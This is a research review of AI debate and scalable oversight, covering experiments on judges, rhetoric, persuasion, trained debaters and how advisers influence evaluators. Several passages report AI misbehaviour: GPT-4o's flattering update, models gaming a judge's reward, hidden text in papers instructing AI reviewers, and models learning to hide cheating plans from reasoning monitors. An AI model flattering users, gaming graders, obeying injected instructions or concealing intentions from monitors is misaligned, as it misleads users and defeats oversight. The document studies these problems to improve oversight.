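*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, used stronger AI debaters and a text hidden from the judges. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In consultancy, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues report that judges agreed more with more persuasive consultants and so became less accurate.

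When the judge can't read the text, debate has an advantage because the opponent can supply the evidence the judge is missing. Suppose the question is why a captain turned his ship back. A consultant who wants the judge to blame a storm quotes a line about dark clouds and leaves out a later passage in which the captain admits he invented the storm. The judge doesn't know this passage exists and may never ask about it. In a debate, the opponent quotes it. If the judge can trust that quotations are genuine, this one settles the question, however well the other side writes.

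An opposing debater helps less when the judge has all the evidence but can't follow it. If one debater says that step 12 of a proof is wrong and the other says it is right, the judge can read the step and still not know whom to believe. Experiments that hide a text from the judge therefore test only whether debate gets the withheld facts to the judge. Missing facts are a real problem in oversight, for example when an AI agent has read thousands of files that its supervisor hasn't.

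Debate doesn't always help when the text is hidden from the judge. In experiments from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates about stories from the same collection didn't make judges more accurate.

### Debate without a hidden text

Carro and colleagues relied on a difference in ability between debaters and judges, rather than giving the debaters private text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of scientific and technological questions before people who weren't experts. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In consultancy, accuracy didn't change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

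*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found a similar contrast with claims about COVID-19. Among judges who already held mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy. An opposing adviser seems to have protected these judges from being talked out of correct beliefs.

Accuracy can be converted into the quantity that matters for an adviser's incentives. If each answer gets argued equally often, the truth's lead over falsehood is twice the accuracy minus 100%:

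| Study | Accuracy after debate | Truth's lead | Accuracy after consultancy | Truth's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human advisers | 84% | 68 points | 74% | 48 points |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI advisers | 78% | 56 points | 80% | 60 points |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, mainstream judges | 71.1% | 42 points | 55.9% | 12 points |
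| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% | 15 points | 48.8% | −2 points |

The studies differ in their questions, judges and debaters, so the table doesn't show that debate has become less effective. The result in the last row is also less certain than its p-value suggests, because the test compared the judges' answers before and after the debate, whereas an adviser's incentive depends on how far 57.6% exceeds 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give a 95% interval of about 47% to 68%. The experiment gives good evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs, but weaker evidence that the truthful debater was more likely to win.

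Combining several judges may help. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by their confidence after the debate, accuracy reached 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

None of these experiments separated the strength of a debater's evidence from the way it argued. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tried to do so at Brown University. For each of four detective stories, two AI debaters accused different suspects, one the culprit and the other innocent. Both debaters knew the whole story, while the judge learned about it only from them. Each debater described the scene, made its case and replied to its opponent, making six turns in total. The debaters could interpret the facts as they liked but could not invent any.

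The researchers then rewrote one side's case and reply in one of four ways:

- *Anchoring* put favourable information where it would shape how the judge read the rest.
- *Verbosity* made the argument longer and added a supporting reason.
- *Fallacies* included false dilemmas, hasty generalisations and similar errors in reasoning.
- *Jargon* added technical or legal language without adding substance.

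The researchers applied each technique to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others. Two versions of each combination gave 64 altered debates, and each story also had one unaltered debate. Each of the 369 participants included in the analysis judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

On average, the rhetoric shifted the verdict 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). In an otherwise even debate, that side would win about 59% of the time. The estimated shifts were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant alone, and the data don't show that any technique works better than another.

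The 8.6-point effect is not an estimate for the average debate, because the researchers selected debates in which the rhetoric worked on a model. Six AI models judged each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if the rhetoric had moved at least one of them towards the side that used it and had moved none the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. If people and models fall for some of the same tricks, the selected debates will move people more than a typical attempt would. But training an adviser is also a form of selection, because it reinforces whatever has won before, so a trained debater's effect could exceed 8.6 points.

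The opponent also had no chance to object to the rhetoric. When the researchers rewrote one side, they left the other side's text unchanged, so its reply still answered the original argument and didn't point out the fallacies or the padding. Liu and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can influence judges even when the other side can respond, but their debates didn't really test this.

A response pointing out the rhetoric might have helped the judges. Only 30% of them correctly identified the side using rhetoric, and they sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But these judges may have been more careful readers, so only a further experiment could show whether telling people about the rhetoric protects them.

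Judges were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference might come from the stories. If the two pairs of stories had equally many judges, overall accuracy was about 52%, a lead of only 4 points for the true side. A shift of 8.6 points would then make the lie more likely to win if only the debater defending it used rhetoric. The same shift would matter much less in the hidden-text debates with human debaters, where the true side led by 68 points.

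### AI systems against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere measured how persuasive current AI systems are. They asked people how far they agreed with a policy proposal, such as one on taxation or immigration, and asked again after they chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader. The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had time to prepare. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did.

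The AI still outperformed the human debaters after they were coached, but it did no better than them when it had to write short messages at human speed. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. The AI systems' effect on opinions mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers reached again five to ten months later.

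These results don't show whether an adviser arguing for the truth would beat one arguing for a falsehood, because a policy proposal has no correct answer to score against and each person heard from one persuader with no opponent. An AI system that persuades better could make a judge more or less accurate, depending on which side it takes and who argues against it.

The AI systems in the study made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers restricted their messages. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's impression that it had lied.

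*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the most persuasive AI settings produced many claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. But for a given number of claims, more inaccuracy didn't make a conversation more persuasive. Falsehoods seem to persuade about as well as facts, and they're easier to produce when the persuader doesn't have to check its claims.

A rule against false statements helps only partly. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), AI systems argued either for or against conspiracy theories. When instructed to use only accurate information, they were much less persuasive arguing for a theory than against it. Arguing for a theory still increased belief somewhat, because a system can mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. In the most accurate quarter of conversations in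 each of three experiments, belief in the theory rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points.

In a debate, the opponent could supply the missing context if it has room. Answering 37 claims properly takes much more space than making them, which is a good reason to limit the length of each turn.

### When both sides use rhetoric

A defender of debate can reply that the honest side may use rhetoric too. If long arguments persuade people, both debaters will write long arguments, and the effects may cancel. The detective-story experiment can't show whether they do, because both sides never used rhetoric in the same debate.

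Some invented figures show what is missing. Suppose the true side wins 60% of plain debates, and rhetoric used by one side alone moves that figure by 9 points in either direction:

| | False side argues plainly | False side uses rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| True side argues plainly | 60% | 51% |
| True side uses rhetoric | 69% | 60% if the effects cancel, 53% if rhetoric hides the evidence |

Each debater does better with rhetoric whatever the other does, so both will use it. In the first case, their both using it doesn't change the result, and the truthful side keeps its 20-point lead. In the second, two long and confusing arguments make the evidence harder to find, and the lead shrinks to 6 points. An experiment that gives rhetoric to one side at a time would show the same 9-point shift in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to measure how often the truthful side wins when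 both sides use rhetoric.

Rhetoric might also help one side more than the other, in which case its effects would not cancel. The main analysis by Liu and colleagues fits a single effect for both sides, so it doesn't test for this. An honest debater also can't copy every technique a dishonest one might use. It can write at length or put its best evidence first, but it can't defend the right answer with a false dilemma and still be arguing honestly.

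*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* comes closest to the needed comparison, because its judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive. This result is encouraging, but the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judges, which gives the true side an advantage that the false side can't easily match with rhetoric. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive while running them, without training them on the judges' verdicts. Carro and colleagues used the same skilled model for both sides, with no hidden text, but didn't vary how much rhetoric it used.

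None of these experiments measured how much advantage the truthful side keeps when both sides use the rhetoric that works best on people and can answer each other. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% accuracy from 53%, such an experiment would need about 780 judgments of plain debates and as many of debates in which both sides use rhetoric.

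## Experiments with model judges and trained debaters

Testing what happens when both debaters use their best rhetoric would take about 1,560 human judgments. Model judges cost much less than human ones, and researchers can use their verdicts to train debaters as well as to test them. But different tricks may work on a model than on a person, so success with one kind of judge doesn't guarantee success with the other.

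Early results with model judges were mixed, and they suggest that the judge is the weak point. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tried debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and found little or no benefit when a weak judge could see everything the debaters saw. Engels and colleagues ran debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Judges did better as their general ability rose, while the debaters' performance stayed flat, as expected when they compete with each other. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their judgments but didn't help the weaker AI models tested as judges.

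### Adding a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tested when debate helps a weak judge that can see the whole problem. A model called the proposer writes an answer. In consultancy, it then defends the answer, and a weaker judge labels it right or wrong. In debate, a second copy of the model, the critic, also reads the answer, decides whether it agrees and argues for its view. Neither model has to defend a position it thinks is wrong, so consultancy is a fairer comparison here than in studies that assign half the consultants a false answer.

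The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce exactly the correct output. They measured the judges with *macro-F1*. For each verdict, "right" or "wrong", an F1 score combines how often the judge is correct when it gives that verdict with the share of cases deserving that verdict that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 74% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because it never finds a wrong answer.

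| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
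| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

In the three successful pairings, debate made the judge 7.3 to 10.0 points less likely to endorse a wrong answer and left it about as likely to reject a right one. Endorsing fewer wrong answers matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later speeches, the judges on these pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In a preliminary test on code, adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference on the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points on the smaller one. A developer labelling answers could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the rest of the debate. Later speeches might still be useful in training, which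 the experiment didn't test.

The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. The original ones told it to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example of its own. The researchers reran the larger Qwen pairing with simpler instructions, and also with a judge as large as the debaters:

| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain in points |
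|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Sceptical | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simple | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Sceptical | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simple | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

Debate scored about 0.84 every time, while consultancy improved. About half of the original 14-point gain came from the sceptical instructions, which made the smaller judge perform worse when it had no critic. The researchers treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate of the gain for this pairing. They didn't rerun the puzzles with simpler instructions, which might shrink the gains there too.

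### When the judge treats criticism as testimony

Debate failed on two pairings. One of the two reasons the paper gives is that the critics were little or no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critics' macro-F1 was slightly below that of a judge that read only the answer on the gpt-oss pairing, and only 0.7 points above it on the small Qwen pairing. All five debater models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone doesn't make a model a useful critic.

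Second, these judges stopped checking once they had a critique to read. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had done its own verification:

| Debaters and judge | Answer alone | Answer with one critique |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 16% |
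| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 61% | 25% |

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's account of their own experiment, describes a success and a failure. In the success, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. The program rejected requests only when s was below n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and approved the program. With a critic, the judge was told the correct minimum and given a failing case. It then tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum can't be below 5, and rejected the program.

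In the failure, a program worked for every n from 1 upwards but gave the wrong result for n = 0, as the critic pointed out. The judge wrote out a table of checks, including one for n = 0, but described a special case that didn't exist in the code. It then confidently rejected the objection.

This kind of influence matters for an adviser's pay. A critic gains from being right when the judge checks its objection against the code, but if the judge only weighs one statement against another, the critic can earn the reward by sounding convincing. The debate theorems avoid this problem by assuming a final judge whose answer doesn't depend on who is arguing or how.

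The critic's effect on the judge's verdicts shows how much a critic could gain from a true objection. On the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's first message lowered the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 35.0 points and raised its acceptance of right answers by 1.8 points. On the gpt-oss pairing, the first message raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.5 points and of right answers by 0.9 points. A critic paid for each rejection would therefore have had good reason to find real bugs with the first judge, but almost no reason to do so with the second.

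The experiment gives some idea of what a true pitch, in the first section's sense, adds, but it doesn't show how far a false objection would have moved either judge. The critics chose their own side and weren't rewarded for winning. When they made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers instead of inventing faults in right ones. On the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 stayed within 3 points of the critic's. That is useful when the critic is honest, but it doesn't show whether the judge would resist a critic trained to win.

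The experiment also does not separate the two explanations for failure, because both conditions failed on the same two pairings. A critic no better than the judge helps little, even if the judge checks every objection, though it could help more if the two make different mistakes. Pairing gpt-oss-20B with a much stronger critic would show whether the judge's failure to check objections is enough on its own to make debate useless.

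### Models that judge their relatives

Each judge in this experiment came from the same family of models as the debaters, so it may have shared their blind spots and favoured their answers. Goel and colleagues found that the judges they tested favoured models similar to themselves. The critics' tendency to approve wrong answers is consistent with shared blind spots or favouritism, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Repeating it with judges from other families would help to identify the cause.

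Without a critic, the proposer's defence made judges more likely to accept its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. Explanations of the puzzles helped judges recognise correct solutions but also led them to endorse more incorrect ones. An adviser paid on the verdict could therefore gain by defending a wrong answer persuasively.

Debate removes some of this bias, because a judge that likes the debaters' style will like it on both sides. But length and order can still favour one debater. In the 2026 measurements described in the first section, stronger judges were less susceptible to padding than a very small one, though not immune. A developer can shuffle the order of the speeches and limit their length, but neither step helps with an error that the judge and both debaters miss.

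### Letting the advisers change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that paying debaters to persuade can conflict with finding the truth. In their alternative, two consultants try to settle their disagreement:

1. Two models answer a question independently, and the procedure continues only if their answers differ.
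2. Each reads the other's argument and names the *crux*, the premise or step on which they disagree.
3. Each states its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five turns. A weaker judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

The researchers tested this on 620 disagreements over expert-level multiple-choice questions, in which exactly one of the two consultants was right at the start. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In debate, both consultants had to keep defending their first answers. In double consultancy, the judge read both consultants' arguments, but the consultants didn't see each other's.

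| Consultants | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Always following the better consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, but most of that advantage came from the second pair. With the first pair, it did slightly worse than double consultancy. A judge who always followed the better consultant on each test would have done better on average than with any of these methods, but would need to know which consultant was better. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones.

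GPT-4o-mini had no obvious preference for its relative GPT-4o. On the hardest test, Humanity's Last Exam, it was right 34.7% of the time after debates between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 32.6% after debates between the two unrelated models. These figures are only weak evidence, because they don't show which consultant GPT-4o-mini followed in each case.

The consultants almost always ended up agreeing, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the consultants effectively decided the answer. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the first pair implies that about 40% of that pair's disagreements ended with both consultants choosing the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an *agreement trap*.

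The researchers attribute good results partly to *calibration*, which means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Consultants' calibration scores, where lower is better, were around 0.1 when they ended a turn on the right answer and around 0.5 when they ended on the wrong one. A model that always claimed high confidence would produce nearly the same pattern, because the researchers counted high confidence as 0.75, which scores 0.06 when the answer is right and 0.56 when it is wrong. Most of the difference therefore comes from sorting the turns by whether the answer was right, so it is weak evidence that better calibration leads to the truth.

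The experiment compared consultants who could concede with those who couldn't. The researchers didn't reward the models for persuasion or truth, so the experiment also doesn't test the conflict between the two. They assume that consultants generally follow instructions, and acknowledge that a dishonest model could exploit both methods.

Paying for the verdict would create a serious problem here. If each consultant earned 1 whenever the judge accepted its final answer, both could earn almost the full amount by immediately agreeing on any answer, the same lazy equilibrium as in the group of reviewers who all say "fine". If each earned 1 only when its first answer won, neither would have a reason to concede, and the procedure would turn back into debate.

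*Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines free-form debate, in which debaters argue without first agreeing on how each claim bears on the answer. Naming a crux narrows the argument, but the consultants must still decide what the crux is. If they choose the wrong one, they can settle it correctly and still give the wrong answer.

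### Training debaters to win

Training is a better test of incentives because debaters can learn to do whatever the judge rewards most. Slides from NYU (2023) describe an early attempt at Anthropic, in which researchers trained Claude 2 debaters with reinforcement learning and also used a judge model to pick the best of several arguments. The debaters gained about 100 Elo points, enough to beat their earlier selves 64% of the time under the usual formula, and the judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78%.

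In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) didn't consider that earlier improvement significant. They trained a calibrated judge and adapted direct preference optimisation for debate. This method makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. Training models to win debates made the judge more accurate, but training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not. This fits the idea that an opponent makes it harder to win with a false argument.

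In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with rewards from a model judge, to test how the answers themselves changed. When a single model trained without an opponent, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy rose only briefly and then fell, because the model had found something the judge rewarded more than correct mathematics. When the researchers used debate instead, reward and accuracy both increased.

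That is the most direct evidence so far that an opponent can help truthful answers survive training. However, the critic in a debate has incentives of its own. In that study the critic earns more whenever the judge's votes turn against a solution, whether or not the solution is right, so it may learn to condemn everything. The invented figures below show how this could affect the proposer:

| What the judge does | Accepts right solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Right solution's advantage | Judge's accuracy if 90% of solutions are right |
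|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears honest criticism | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 78% |
| Hears constant condemnation but notices some real errors | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 45% |
| Rejects nearly everything the critic condemns | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 18% |

In the second row, the judge is wrong more often than it is right, but the proposer still earns much more reward by writing a correct solution. Training could therefore keep improving the solutions while the verdicts got worse. In the third row, the proposer has no reason to be correct. The difference in reward is a better measure than accuracy, because accuracy alone would make the second row look like a failure.

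*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a measure that compares what an agent earns for telling the truth with what it earns for deceiving the judge. Unlike an accuracy score from a debate with fixed sides, this measure can apply to many methods of oversight.

### An equilibrium that training doesn't find

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train the prover and estimator from the prover-estimator protocol. Both started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The prover split claims about long stories into sub-claims for the estimator to assess. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human who checks the final claims.

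The estimator was trained on the checkers' labels after every round, using the Brier score. The prover was trained after every fifth round with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Training lasted up to 100 rounds.

Guan and Hou report in their abstract that the agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Their detailed results support a weaker conclusion. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, its Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover also barely changed from the original model, so it can't have learned a new way to exploit the estimator. Guan and Hou say that a prover that never learned would probably have behaved much the same.

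Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story. The largest model needed four days for 120 rounds. Guan and Hou call the failures structural, but also list small models, shallow debates and noisy checks among the likely causes. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

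The experiment also isn't a clean test of pay that an adviser can influence, because separate checkers labelled the sub-claims for the estimator and the prover's reward partly depended on reaching the correct final answer. Those labels should have made learning easier than it would be with only the verdict of a judge who had been swayed. It is discouraging that the agents still didn't learn, but their failure shows more about the difficulty of training small models than about the protocol's incentives.

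The results illustrate why a good equilibrium may be hard to reach. Training doesn't start at the equilibrium, and it changes a model according to the rewards the model happens to receive. If an estimator assigns 50% to every sub-claim, it is off by 50 points whether the sub-claim is true or false, so the prover gains nothing by choosing its sub-claims carefully. And if the sub-claims make no sense, the estimator gains little by moving away from 50%.

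Even a protocol that clearly favors truth can give a weak training signal. In the sensitive-debate example with ρ = 4 and three levels, a liar may lose only one debate in 64. If GRPO compares eight attempts at one question and the model lies in all of them, it has an 88% chance of winning all eight. Every attempt then earns the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. More attempts would help, and so would a protocol that catches lies more often, even if its theoretical guarantee were no stronger.

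Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator on clean examples before training the prover against it, which would give the prover a more stable opponent. The developer would still have to check that the estimator stays accurate once the prover starts searching for the estimator's mistakes.

### Questions nobody can check

All these experiments used questions with known answers. The successful code debate also depended on the critic being able to give a small input on which the program failed, which the judge could work through. A critic of a research plan might say that an experiment overlooks another possible cause. The judge would then have to decide whether that cause is plausible and how much it matters, with no equivalent of running the program.

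In pilot debates on mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the correct final answer through steps that made no sense, even on recently released olympiad problems. A critic could correctly show that a step was wrong and so lead the judge to reject a right answer. They suggested grading the individual steps instead of the final answer. They later rewrote the post to include a mathematics setting, which they say strengthens their results.

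The answer key can also be wrong. Debates about another set of programming tasks, BigCodeBench, exposed cases where the tests didn't match the written specification, and the researchers used these cases to build a corrected version of the benchmark. A good objection can therefore improve the answer key, if someone investigates it instead of automatically counting it as a mistake.

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic beats the judge on a small sample with known answers before using debate on new questions. They also recommend reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks what the critic says. Such a test can rule out a bad judge. If a model invents a special case in a short program, we have little reason to trust it with a research plan. But passing a test on code doesn't show that the judge can assess a research plan, especially if training rewards debaters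 for finding the claims it can't check.

A stronger test would be to train debaters on a model judge's verdicts about research plans, then have experts spend much longer reviewing a random sample of those plans. The training reward would have to exclude the experts' findings. If the judge's approval kept rising while the experts' ratings fell, the debaters would have learned to win without giving better advice.

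## Influence on evaluators in systems in use, and how to measure it

Approval has already diverged from quality outside the laboratory, in a case where the judges were ChatGPT's users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

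### Approval from ChatGPT's users

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, including the new signal from users' ratings, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial individually. An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.1 above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.3 higher. The frank answer gets the higher total reward as long as the ratings make up less than 25% of it. If the ratings' share starts at zero and two changes each add 15 percentage points, either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead.

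Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also looked good, though none measured flattery specifically. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it used the same kind of judge, and partly the same kind of rating, as the training signal, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in it. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

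The episode shows that users' ratings can reward answers that a more careful judge would rate lower. It doesn't show how large the effect was, or how users would have rated a frank answer to the same question. To measure both, OpenAI would have needed users' ratings of flattering and frank answers, along with a verdict from someone the answers hadn't flattered.

### Hidden text for AI reviewers

In 2025, readers found hidden text addressed to AI reviewers in some research papers. A person wouldn't notice the text, but a language model could read it as an instruction to judge the paper favourably. Here the author is the adviser, and the reward is a good review. Della Penna describes such attacks as a failure to separate the data in a report from commands to the system reading it.

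The discovery shows that some authors expected AI systems to review their work and tried to influence them. It doesn't show that the hidden text changed any review. It also gives little idea of how common the practice is, because nobody can count the undetected cases. But the effect on a particular AI reviewer would be easy to measure by running it many times on a paper with and without the hidden text and comparing the scores.

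### Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning

A developer can also hide a model's reasoning from the judge. Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this reasoning may contain things that training penalises in the final answer, such as an intention to misbehave. An automated monitor can look for these signs. If the judge also read the reasoning and penalised bad intentions in it, the model could earn more reward by leaving them out of its reasoning.

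On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines recommending that automated graders not see a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Hiding the reasoning closes one route by which a model could influence its own label, but the model can still influence the label through its final answer, which the grader sees.

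Developers can also reopen the route by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic trained against Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in around 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident.

If graders saw the reasoning in a random 8% of episodes, the reasoning could change the chance of any particular label by at most 8 percentage points. If all the exposed episodes involved one kind of task, the effect on that kind of task could be much larger. A model normally gets no extra reward for stating a bad intention openly, so its truthful margin is zero and even slight leakage can make hiding the intention more rewarding.

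A monitor can create the same problem if its alarms affect training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checking during training how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Suppose a developer used such a monitor to discard every run in which a model wrote that it planned to cheat. In the remaining cheating runs, the model would not have stated its plan. If those runs earned the full reward, training would teach the model to cheat without mentioning it.

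### Comparing verdicts on altered reports

These cases don't provide a figure for leakage, the largest distance between the label that settles the adviser's pay and a reference label that the adviser doesn't influence. Della Penna proposes estimating it by changing one adviser's report and keeping everything else the same. For an AI system that reviews code, the test could work as follows:

1. Choose a code change, and fix the company's decision about it, the test results and the other reviewers' reports.
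2. Prepare several versions of the reviewer's report, such as the original, a rewording with the same claims, a shortened version without the arguments, a blank placeholder and a report with the opposite conclusion.
3. Show each version to the judge many times, starting afresh each time, and record how often it answers "fine" or "faulty".
4. Compare these frequencies with one another and with the verdicts of an auditor who hasn't seen the report.
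5. Repeat the test on other code changes, and look for the largest gap as well as the average.

Comparing the versions measures the report's influence. Comparing them with the auditor's verdicts also detects any bias the judge had from the start. OpenAI's trial with users resembled the third step, because it changed the answers and recorded how people reacted. But it had no equivalent of the auditor, so higher approval could have meant either better answers or more flattery.

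Large effects take few runs to detect. If a judge answers "fine" in 140 of 200 runs with one version and in 60 of 200 with another, the gap is 40 points, with a 95% interval of about 31 to 49. Small effects take many more. The code reviewer in the earlier example stayed honest only if leakage was below 7.5 points, and measuring a gap to within 2.5 points can take about 3,100 runs of each version. A model judge can start afresh every time, but people remember what they have read, so a test with human judges needs different people for each version.

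Fixing the decision can also create situations that never arise in practice. Suppose the company merges a code change whenever the reviewer says "fine" and rejects it otherwise. A test that combined a report of "faulty" with a merged change might measure the judge's reaction to the contradiction. Della Penna's definition excludes such impossible combinations, so the tester should compare different wordings of "fine" for a merged change. In consultancy and plain debate, the verdict is the decision, and fixing it would leave nothing to measure, so the tester has to let it vary.

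Della Penna also suggests showing the judge more and more of the report while holding the decision fixed, and plotting truth's lead against the estimated leakage at each stage. His theorem limits how fast the lead can fall, and the plot would show how close a real judge comes to that limit. He proposes these experiments but reports no results.

### Why testing gives only a lower bound

If a test finds a gap of 3 points, the leakage could still be 40 points, because leakage is the worst case over all reports and situations, and the tester has tried only some of them. An adviser in training may try far more. If one phrasing in a thousand sways the judge, a test of 100 random reports will miss it about 90% of the time. An adviser that makes 10,000 attempts will find such a phrasing ten times on average, and training will reinforce it whenever it raises the reward.

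Written assessments are harder to compare than yes-or-no verdicts. A tester can train a classifier to guess from the judge's assessment which of two reports the judge had read. If it guesses correctly 60% of the time on new assessments, half of them following each report, the total variation distance (TV) is at least 0.20, because even the best possible classifier is right only (1 + TV)/2 of the time. A classifier that does no better than chance doesn't show that the distance is zero, because another classifier might do better.

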